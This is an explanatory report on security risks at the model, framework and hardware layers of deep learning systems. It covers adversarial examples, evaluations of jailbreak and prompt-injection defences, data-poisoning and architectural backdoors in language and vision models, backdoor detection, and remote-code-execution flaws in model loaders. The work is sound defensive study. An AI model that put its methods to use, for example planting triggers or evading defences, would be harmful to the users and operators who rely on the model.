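# The layers of a deep learning system (model, framework and hardware) and the security risks that enter at each

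## The three layers and the path of one prediction through them

A deep learning system is a trained neural network together with the software and machines that run it. The network turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer, through a very large number of multiplications and additions. The system's security depends on the network, the software and the machines. However, Hong (2021) observed in a doctoral dissertation that most earlier work had treated neural networks as an isolated mathematical concept, and had therefore left out the threats that arise when a network interacts with hardware and other system components.

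The model layer is the trained network as a mathematical object. It consists of the weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what the network computes, and the computational graph, which lists the network's operations and the order in which data flows through them. The framework layer is all the software between the model and the chip. It includes libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, the loaders that read model files, the compilers that translate operations into machine instructions, the drivers that pass work to the chip, and inference servers, which keep a model in memory and answer requests from many users. The hardware layer consists of processors, memory and the links between them. Large models mostly run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Some papers call the hardware layer the architecture layer,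 a term easily confused with a network's architecture, which is the design of its graph.

Each layer relies on the one below it, mostly without checking. Tracing a single request to a language model from the user's text to the memory chips and back shows where the layers rely on each other in this way.

### Loading the model

The path of a prediction begins before any user sends a request. When vLLM, an open-source inference server, starts up, it claims a GPU, builds the network's structure, loads the weights, optionally compiles the model, and reserves GPU memory for future requests (Gordic, *Inside vLLM*).

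The makers of the main frameworks warn users not to assume, as they tend to, that a model file from someone else is only data. TensorFlow's security policy describes models as programs in the form of computational graphs, and equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. PyTorch's *Security Policy* takes the same position and recommends that developers distribute the weights separately from the Python code. This separation helps only to the extent that the loader is secure. GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw in the loading mode that PyTorch restricts to weights.

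Compiling the graph adds the assumption that the compiled program computes the same function. A matrix multiplication is a single entry in the graph, but a GPU needs instructions specific to its hardware generation. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*, which documents the company's system for general computing on GPUs, describes how a compiler turns source code into an intermediate language, PTX, and then into binary code for a particular generation of chip. The driver can also perform this last step while an application is running. It caches the result and discards it when the operator upgrades the driver, so an upgrade can change the machine code even if the model stays the same.

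### From text to text

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of France. The request reaches the inference server, which *LLM-Emu* (2026) describes as sitting between the web interface and the libraries of GPU code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The server puts the request in a queue, and a scheduler selects the requests for the next round of computation.

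The framework then walks the computational graph. Pan and Li (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*, give the operations. Each token number selects an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and the embeddings pass through a series of transformer layers, which are stages of the network with the same structure and different weights. The attention operation in each stage lets earlier tokens influence the current one. It multiplies the current embedding *x* by three weight matrices to obtain a query *q*, a key and a value. The keys and values of the tokens so far form the rows of two matrices, *K* and *V*, and attention computes, leaving out a scaling factor,

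*u* = softmax(*qK*ᵀ)*V*

where softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that sum to one. The framework adds *u* to *x*. A feed-forward network then computes max(0, *xW*₁ + *b*₁)*W*₂ + *b*₂, in which the matrices *W* and the vectors *b* again come from training. Apart from some normalisation, a transformer layer contains little else, so almost everything that distinguishes one trained model from another of the same design is in the entries of these matrices.

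For each operation, the framework calls a kernel, a small program that performs that operation on a GPU. (The core of an operating system is also called a kernel; this report always calls it the "operating-system kernel".) According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, an application always starts on the CPU, the general-purpose processor, which copies data to the GPU's memory and launches kernels there. One launch often starts millions of threads, each of which uses its position to determine which part of the data it handles. The framework gives the kernel memory addresses and sizes, and depends on it to stay within them whatever input the user sends.

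Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, traced how NVIDIA's driver gets the launch to the chip. One part of the driver runs with operating system privileges and maps memory, which means it sets which physical memory a program's addresses refer to. The other part runs inside the program's own process. It translates a request into hardware commands, writes these into a buffer, adds the buffer's address and length to a queue, and then writes to a "doorbell", a register on the GPU that signals new work. The GPU fetches the commands, carries them out, and reports completion by writing an agreed value to an agreed place in memory.

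This arrangement is fast because the operating-system kernel takes no part in individual submissions, but it also means that nothing inspects what a program asks the GPU to do when it submits work. The separation between programs therefore depends on the memory maps that the driver set up beforehand, and it holds only if no program's map leads to another program's data.

Once the commands arrive, the chip reads the weights. Gordic points out that producing one token requires loading all of them, so memory speed limits this phase more than arithmetic does. (Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token, are a partial exception.) A model with seven billion weights of two bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes, and the GPU reads all 14 for every round of tokens. The server writes the weights into memory once, at startup, and none of the steps Gordic lists for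 a round of generation checks them against the file. The software relies on memory to keep what was written and on the arithmetic units to return correct results. If one weight changes, the changed value enters every later computation that uses it, for every user of that copy, until somebody reloads the model.

At the end of the graph, the framework multiplies the last token's embedding by one more matrix and applies softmax, which yields a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. A sampler picks either the most probable entry or a random one weighted by these probabilities. The server converts the chosen number back into text, adds the token to the sequence and repeats the round until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. An answer such as "Paris" may take a single round, while a long one takes thousands.

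### A weight in memory

Many models store each weight in 16 bits. In the half-precision floating-point format, 1 bit gives the sign, 5 bits give an exponent and 10 bits give a fraction, and together they stand for the value

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

The number 0.5 is positive, so its sign bit is 0. The exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary, because 14 − 15 = −1 and 2⁻¹ is one half. The fraction is zero, so the memory holds 0 01110 0000000000. The formula covers exponent fields from 1 to 30. A field of all zeros is for zero and very small numbers, and a field of all ones is for infinity and results that are not numbers.

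These sixteen bits differ greatly in importance. Changing the last fraction bit turns 0.5 into about 0.5005, which would rarely matter, but changing the leftmost exponent bit multiplies 0.5 by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Another format, bfloat16, has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, so it covers a wider range of values in coarser steps. Both formats use every bit to encode the number, leaving none to check whether the value is correct.

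### The KV cache and its tenants

Attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens in every round. Inference servers store them in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) treats this cache as infrastructure in its own right and divides the work on a request into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. In decode, it processes one new token at a time and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

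The cache grows with the length of the conversation. A model with 32 transformer layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes, per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens therefore takes up about 1.3 gigabytes. Across many requests, the cache can reach tens of gigabytes, and *LLMRunner* (2026) identifies it as the main consumer of GPU memory.

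Servers therefore economise on it in ways that affect privacy. By default, vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and allocates them from a common pool. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse the earlier blocks. Gordic explains that a block remains valid after its request has finished, until the server needs the space. The server can thus use data derived from one person's prompt to process another person's. An operator can limit this by adding a value, called a "salt", to the identifier of the first block, so that only requests with the same salt share blocks.

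Sharing of this kind is normal in commercial systems. A tenant is one of several customers or programs that use the same server or GPU. When tenants run their own programs, the memory maps keep them apart. When they only send requests to the same model, the separation is weaker. vLLM joins the sequences of a round into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks to confine each request's attention to its own tokens. A single program enforces this separation, with no hardware boundary between customers.

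In both cases every tenant assumes that the others cannot read its data, but it is not obvious who is responsible for ensuring this. Under TensorFlow's policy, those who deploy the software are responsible for designing tenant isolation, its absence is not considered a vulnerability in TensorFlow, and flaws in GPUs are referred to the hardware vendor.

### Where the borders lie

Papers divide the stack differently. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes application, framework and building blocks (third-party libraries), all of them software. A division into application, software and hardware appeared in 2024, and *Cascade* (2026) reuses it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has five service layers: model supply, inference runtime, interface, context assembly and output. This scheme helps show who controls each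 part of a rented service, but it puts the serving software and the shared GPU in one layer. Model, framework and hardware are more useful layers for tracing failed assumptions. At each border between them, the network changes form, first from a function to a program and then from a program to stored bits, and responsibility usually passes from one supplier to another.

The borders between layers are not always clear. NVIDIA likens its driver to an operating system for the GPU. The driver is software that runs on the CPU, but it also compiles code and writes directly to hardware registers, and a fault in it may be hard to tell from a fault in the chip. The border between model and framework is also unclear, because a compiler that rearranges operations produces something other than the graph the designers wrote. Drivers and compilers both count as framework here because they are software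 between the model and the chip.

### Threat models and security goals

Whether a weakness matters depends on the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. An attacker who can only type questions has very different options from one who supplied the model file or who rents time on the same GPU. Researchers in different fields assume different threat models and don't always state them. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers working on encrypted inference assume a curious provider, while those working on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, assume an honest provider and a malicious user. A defence that works under one of these threat models may be useless under the other.

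An attacker threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, three goals that MLSysBook's textbook chapter *Security & Privacy* includes in its definition of machine-learning security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the weights, prompts and answers. Integrity means that nobody can alter the data or the computation without permission, and availability means that the service works when its users need it. Accidents can also defeat integrity and availability without an attacker.

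| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Goal most directly at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model file is only data | Loading a file can run somebody else's code | All three |
| The compiled program computes the same function | Users get a model that differs from the one its developers tested | Integrity |
| Framework code stays within its own memory, whatever the input | A crafted request can crash the server or take it over | Availability, and in a takeover all three |
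| Memory keeps what was written and arithmetic is correct | Weights or results change without warning | Integrity |
| Other tenants cannot read the data | Prompts, answers or weights leak | Confidentiality |

The system can still do harm if all of these assumptions hold. For example, if an attacker has tampered with the training data, a correctly working loader, compiler and chip will still run whatever behavior the network learned from that data.

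## Risks in the model itself: inputs, training data and network design

Attacks on the function a model computes differ in what the attacker must control. An attacker who can only send inputs can search for ones the model gets wrong, or use its answers to copy the model or recover some of its training data. An attacker who can add to the training data can change the function itself. An attacker who supplies the network's design can add behaviour that training does not alter.

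### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. In *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems*, He, Meng and colleagues (2019) credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that changes too small for a person to notice can mislead a neural network.

The attacker solves an optimisation problem that mirrors training. Training uses a loss function *L*, which measures how far the model's output *F*(*x*) is from the correct answer *y*, and adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

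maximise *L*(*F*(*x* + δ), *y*) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

Here δ is the change to the input, and ε limits the change to any single input value, such as the brightness of one pixel. The limit is a rough substitute for the requirement that a person would still see the same picture. According to He and colleagues, researchers measure the distance between the original and changed inputs in several ways, all of which need improvement.

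A linear model makes it clear how small changes add up. Take a model with 1,000 inputs that computes the score *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀ + *b* and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one, so that each change pushes the score upwards by ε|*wᵢ*|. With weights of average size 0.01 and a change of 0.1 to each input, the total shift is

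0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1

An input with a score of −0.5 then gets +0.5, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes". Random noise of the same size would shift the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, adding or subtracting 0.1 at random typically shifts the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.03. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail against someone who knows the signs of its weights. The gap widens with more inputs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. For weights of a given size, the deliberate shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with its square root.

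Close to any given input, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. The attacker takes a small step along the gradient, recalculates it and repeats, keeping δ within the limit. Calculating the gradient requires access to the network's weights. An attacker without them can train a substitute on the target's outputs and attack that instead, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

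Text is harder to alter than an image, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found gradient methods unreliable against language models and recommend methods that work on the text directly. They tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in text that the model reads. Their attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 participants, and could be adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Two defences that reword the prompt stopped all but about 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adapted search got past both more than 95% of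 the time. Three others that trained the model on examples of attacks were not robust either.

The same thing happened with image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. They gave their own attackers ample computing power to learn whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. Such defences may still stop people who reuse old attacks. The experiments also predate the models of 2026, but there is no reason to expect a different outcome for a newer defence that its developers have tested only against a fixed list of attacks.

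An attacker needs to control only the input, so an operator can't prevent attempts. Limiting what a wrong answer can do is more dependable than trying to recognise every bad input. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text in a chatbot can, in a model connected to other tools, become a command to send, write or execute something. Restricting those tools doesn't make the model more robust, but it limits the damage even when an input gets past every filter.

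### Extracting the model or its training data

Ordinary queries can also expose the model and its training data. In model extraction, an attacker sends chosen inputs through the public interface and uses the answers to build a copy. The linear model above has 1,001 unknown numbers, so 1,001 well-chosen queries that return exact scores determine it completely. A deep network is harder to copy, but a substitute trained on its answers may be close enough to be useful. He and colleagues note that the attacker can also use the substitute, whose weights are visible, to prepare adversarial examples. Language models can repeat memorised passages from their training data, especially rare or duplicated ones, according to Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, and membership inference estimates whether a particular record was in the training set. Rate limits and monitoring slow these attacks, though a patient attacker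 can spread the queries over time and across many accounts. Removing duplicates and private records before training is a stronger defence for the data, because a model cannot repeat a record it was never trained on. This does not protect secrets in prompts, logs or connected databases, which need their own access controls.

### Backdoors through poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. It often serves to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Let *G*(*x*) be the input *x* with the trigger added, and *t* the output that the attacker wants. The weights *w* of a backdoored model minimise a sum of two parts:

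Σ *L*(*F*_w(*x*), *y*) + λ Σ *L*(*F*_w(*G*(*x*)), *t*)

The first part is small when the model answers correctly on clean inputs, which is why ordinary tests find nothing wrong. The second is small when the model gives the attacker's output on inputs with the trigger, and λ sets its weight. An attacker who runs the training can choose λ. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the victim's data set relies on the victim's normal training to minimise both parts, and the share of poisoned examples takes the place of λ.

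On this reasoning, a larger data set should dilute the poison, so earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a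 total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, which is harmless and easy to measure through perplexity, a score that is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

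Dilution had little effect within this range. In Anthropic's plots of the results, 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, the opposite of what dilution predicts. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples the model saw. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to obey harmful requests followed by a trigger, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Similar-looking phrases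 did not set off the backdoor, so users would be unlikely to discover it by accident.

The danger to a finished commercial assistant remains uncertain. The study's largest model had 13 billion weights, and the behaviours planted in pretraining were simple. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety rules. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the full process companies use to turn a raw model into a product.

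An attacker must also get the documents into the data set. Anthropic argues that this was already the main obstacle, rather than the number of documents, since someone who could place one page could make it longer. This may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would make up about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That is over a thousand times the share that sufficed for the 13-billion-weight model.

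Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Defenders can use this advantage by filtering the data and recording where it came from. But a filter that looks for large quantities of suspicious text is badly suited to catching an attack that uses only 250 documents, and the defender doesn't know the trigger.

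### Finding and removing a backdoor in the weights

Most users of a model never see its training data and can only examine the finished model. In 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA started its TrojAI programme to develop ways of detecting backdoors in such cases. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has others for comparison, but in large networks the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would produce suspicious behaviour. It needs much more computation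 but was arguably more successful, particularly as the models grew.

Both approaches produce false alarms, partly because clean models contain accidental backdoors. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut just like a planted trigger. A detector that flags the shortcut has found a real weakness, but not evidence of sabotage.

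An experiment by Reese and colleagues suggests that backdoor detection may become less reliable when the attacker adapts. In a round with language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, but the round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on twelve models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of change had reduced performance only slightly. An attacker who expects many opportunities may accept a trigger that works less often, particularly if it also makes the backdoor harder to find.

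Backdoors are easier to detect if the defender can isolate the changes to a model. People often customise a large model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that they distribute separately. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a single number, computed from the sizes of an adapter's weight matrices, was enough to flag backdoored adapters in its experiments. The calculation took less than a second for a model with 1.5 billion weights and required no knowledge of the trigger. The method fails once the adapter is merged into the main model, because the defender can no longer separate the changes from the original weights. An attacker who knows which number the defender checks could also try to keep it within the normal range.

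Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Defenders can reject suspicious inputs, try to clean the trigger out of them, or retrain and prune the model, but Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs to search and triggers can be abstract ideas instead of fixed words. Even a perfect check of the original weights could miss backdoors that appear only after compilation or quantization, or that an attacker creates later by flipping bits in memory.

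### Backdoors in the graph

A user who distrusts the weights can discard them and retrain the same network on clean data. This removes a backdoor from the weights but leaves the supplier's network design unchanged. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in the design itself by adding a connection from the input image past most of the network to a late layer. Operations along this connection produced a value close to zero for ordinary images, but if the image contained a small checkerboard pattern, the value was large enough to overwhelm the network's normal calculations.

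Training cannot easily remove such a path, because training changes weights and the path has none. Clean data do not contain the trigger, so during training the path adds nothing to the output and causes no errors that the other weights could learn to correct. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that the trigger must be precise for the backdoor to survive training. If ordinary images set it off during training, the rest of the network can learn to cancel its effect.

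The researchers compared their backdoor with two in the weights, one planted through poisoned data and one made by editing the weights of a finished model. On a standard set of images in ten categories, the network with the graph backdoor classified 80.2% of clean images correctly and 10.0% of those with the trigger, no better than guessing. The poisoned network performed almost identically. The researchers then trained the networks further on other data. The edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data and the poisoned one faded gradually, while the graph backdoor remained. When they reset all the weights and trained the networks from scratch to recognise celebrities, only the graph backdoor remained. In one example, the trigger made the network identify every face as Will Smith.

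The attacker could not have chosen Will Smith in advance. Someone who does not know the future weights can disrupt the output but cannot easily direct it to a particular answer. Attackers gain more control when users keep the supplied weights, as they usually do with large models. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, built backdoors of this kind into models that process images and text. At one layer, their modified graph replaces the internal representation φ(*x*) with

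φ(*x*) + *s* · *T*(*x*)

where *T*(*x*) is about 1 if the text contains the trigger and about 0 otherwise. The fixed vector *s* is the average difference between the model's internal representations of two sets of prompts, multiplied by a chosen strength. One set shows the behaviour that the attacker wants, and the other does not. Adding *s* pushes the model towards that behaviour.

In experiments, the trigger made two models refuse legitimate questions about images in 98.7% to 100% of cases without changing accuracy on clean inputs. Other versions made models label harmful pictures as harmless or name the wrong make of car. The trigger test has no trainable parameters, so fine-tuning leaves it intact. But the vector *s* is meaningful only relative to the weights the attacker calculated it from, so after training from scratch the trigger would probably disrupt the model's output rather than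 produce the targeted effect.

To plant any of these backdoors, an attacker must control the model's definition, either as program code or as an exported graph, but needs no access to the victim's data or servers. Loading only the weights into a definition from a trusted source would exclude the added operations, which is another reason to follow PyTorch's advice to distribute the weights and definition separately. The advice is harder to follow with ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, because an ONNX file contains the graph itself. *ShadowLogic* (2025), which hides conditional logic in the ONNX graph of a language model, notes that the documentation for ONNX Runtime, which runs these files, describes no built-in way to check a graph's integrity or sign it. A signature would reveal tampering after signing, but not a backdoor that the supplier had already added.

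### Inspecting the graph

A backdoor in the graph consists of a limited number of operations that somebody can in principle read, unlike one spread over billions of weights, but in practice people miss it. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of two model definitions. The backdoor made up 1% to 1.5% of each altered file. In the first 15 minutes, before any warning, nobody raised a security concern, and most participants preferred the backdoored version (8 of 14 for one model and 10 of 14 for the other). The researchers then explained what kind of backdoor might be present and allowed five more minutes. One person found one of the two backdoors, and several others marked harmless code as suspicious. The group was small and had little time, but unlike real reviewers, the participants knew exactly which files to read.

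Automated inspection can look for the features that a backdoor needs. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting designs with a path from input to output that avoids all trained weights, and searching for components whose output always stays within the same fixed bounds. A path without trained weights lets a backdoor survive complete retraining. Rejecting such paths is less useful if the attacker expects the user to keep the weights, because the backdoor can then detect its trigger in values that the trained layers have already processed. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no major benchmark labels the malicious parts of a graph in detail, so researchers cannot readily compare how completely different methods find and repair them.

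Briglia and colleagues' detector monitors the model while it runs. It measures how much the internal representation changes from each layer to the next, learns the normal pattern from clean inputs and flags inputs that deviate from it. For one model it caught all 500 inputs with the trigger and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. For the other it caught 92.4% and wrongly flagged 9.9%. Even the lower rate would mean about 26,000 false alarms per million clean requests. In the first model, the alarms could also be traced to the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases, which would help an investigator. But the detector cannot detect anything until someone uses the trigger, and an attacker who knows how it works has an incentive to make the trigger's effect on the representation smaller.

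A proof about the graph gives a firmer guarantee, but only against one kind of harm. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that a few added operations can copy data between requests that a server processes together as a batch. A user who knows the trigger can then receive another user's answer or replace it. The server's separation of users doesn't prevent this, because the copying happens inside the model.

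Their countermeasure gives each user a number and tracks, through every operation in the graph, whose input could have influenced each value. For each value, it stores only the lowest and highest of these numbers. A value that depends only on user 2's input has the pair (2, 2). Combining it with a value from user 3 gives (2, 3). If an output has two different numbers, data can leak between users. If every output has only its own user's number, the graph cannot pass information between users. The check does not rely on recognising a known backdoor, so an attacker cannot defeat it by redesigning the trigger.

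Küchler and colleagues applied the check to 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It proved 361 of them safe, found leaks in 269, and reached no verdict on the other 1,050. The leaks were apparently unintentional and came from an operation that reduces the precision of numbers. This operation first looks up the smallest and largest values in the entire batch, so one user's data slightly affects how the model rounds another's. The method works only if the sizes of tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass through the graph, do not depend on the data. It also needs a rule for every operation, and the rules are difficult to maintain as new operations appear.

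Each proof covers one set of input sizes, so an operator must repeat the check for every size in use. Otherwise, the model could contain a backdoor that works only at a size nobody checked. The proof also assumes that the server returns each answer to the right user and that the compiler translates the graph without changing what it computes.

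## Model files: how loading a model can run code or leak memory

A malicious model file can do harm while the loader is reading it, before the network has computed anything, whereas a backdoored model does harm when someone uses it. The damage can go well beyond wrong answers, because the loader runs with the permissions of the person or server that started it and can usually reach the same passwords, keys and documents.

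### What a model file contains

A downloaded model is often a folder of several files. The weights take up nearly all the space. A configuration file gives the network's type and dimensions, which the loader uses to build the structure that the weights go into. Some formats, such as ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, store the whole computational graph. A tokenizer file holds the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into tokens. Chat models also come with a chat template, which arranges the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the earlier answers into the single text that the model processes. Some models also include Python code, usually because their design is too new for the standard libraries.

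A loader should copy the weights and interpret the configuration, tokenizer and template. It should run only the code, and only if the user has agreed. Most attacks on model files make the loader run something it should only have copied or interpreted. For example, CSO Online's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE flaw enables stealthy compromise via AI model configs* (2026) mentions an attack in which small changes to a tokenizer file led to code execution.

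### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) calls it the most popular format for pretrained models. PyTorch normally stores models as pickles inside a ZIP archive, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026).

A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out one by one, keeping intermediate results on a stack. For the complex number 3 + 4i, the instructions are roughly these:

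1. Find the function called "complex" and put it on the stack.
2. Put the numbers 3 and 4 on the stack.
3. Call the function with these two numbers and keep the result.

This method is flexible, since Python can rebuild almost any object by calling whatever function creates it. That flexibility also makes it dangerous, because the file specifies which function to call, and some Python functions run operating system commands. If an attacker's pickle specifies one of those functions and a command, Python runs the command while reading the file, even if the victim never uses the model.

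The pickle format is designed to let a file run code when it is loaded, so no patch can remove the danger without also breaking legitimate files. Servers that accept pickles over a network have the same problem.

### Weights-only loading

PyTorch addresses this risk with a restricted loader that rejects any function outside an approved list. The list covers the functions needed to rebuild tensors and simple containers for them. Pradhan and colleagues note that this weights-only mode is now on by default. An approved list is better than a list of forbidden functions because it also blocks dangerous functions that nobody thought to forbid.

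The restriction can still fail if a file reaches code that does not apply it. The best-known case is CVE-2025-32434 (a CVE number publicly identifies one known software vulnerability). In the advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou reported that a file could run commands even with the weights-only setting on. PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe, so people had turned it on to protect themselves. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions up to 2.5.1 as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed. Pluto Security found a similar flaw a year later, and its *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* attributes the PyTorch failure to a neighbouring code path that the setting did not control. The weights-only flaw that GitHub described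 in 2026 is separate.

Pradhan and colleagues tested the restricted loader on 3,000 models into which they had inserted harmful pickles. It rejected all 2,000 models that used the first two types of attack, but only 39 of the 1,000 that used the third. The third type changed what an approved function name referred to, and the loader checks only the name. The researchers propose checking that nobody has tampered with the Python environment before trusting the names in it.

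The same loader rejected only 54 of 3,000 ordinary models, so most PyTorch users lose little by using it. Drawing up such lists for every library that saves models as pickles is harder. PickleBall, a research tool, derives each library's list from that library's source code. In a comparison by Ali and Case, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also 51 of 252 harmless ones.

### A configuration file that fetched code

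Transformers is Hugging Face's Python library for downloading and assembling models. A model's repository, the online folder that holds its files, may include Python code, but Transformers is supposed to run that code only if the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code". The setting is off by default, and many organisations forbid staff to turn it on. The vulnerability CVE-2026-4372 let a configuration file run code even when the setting was off.

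Pluto Security traced the flaw to three design decisions. First, the library copied every entry in a downloaded configuration file into an internal object, including private entries that only the library should set. Second, one of these private entries selected the program that computes the attention operation. Third, a feature introduced in March 2025 let the library fetch such programs from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish GPU kernels packaged with Python code. If the private entry named such a package, the library downloaded it and ran its code without prompting the user.

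An attacker therefore needed only one extra line in a configuration file and a package for that line to point to. The attack worked even if the weights were genuine and in a safe format. The developers had seen part of the danger. The library deleted the private entry when it saved a configuration and overrode the corresponding public entry when it loaded one, but it didn't filter out the private entry on loading.

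According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had installed the optional "kernels" package. The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution … in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 and does not mention the package. The narrower range is probably right, because the researchers who found the flaw traced it to a change made on 29 August 2025.

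Vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads in the 27 weeks before the fix. One organisation's test systems may download the same package many times a day, so this figure does not count the machines at risk. The "kernels" package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% of that figure. Pluto Security argues that the condition concentrated the risk without reducing it, because "kernels" is common on GPU servers that hold valuable data and credentials. The download figures suggest that the condition both concentrated and reduced the risk.

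Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, less than two weeks after the report. Configuration files can no longer set the private entry or a similar one, and kernels from outside Hugging Face's own collection now require "trust_remote_code". The second change is the stronger protection, because the first blocks only two names and will not help if developers later add another dangerous entry and forget to block it.

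The release notes mentioned an unspecified security vulnerability among routine kernel fixes, and the CVE record appeared only on 24 May, 81 days after the release. Around that time, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. In its assessment in MITRE's record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation as of 26 May.

### Formats that store plain numbers

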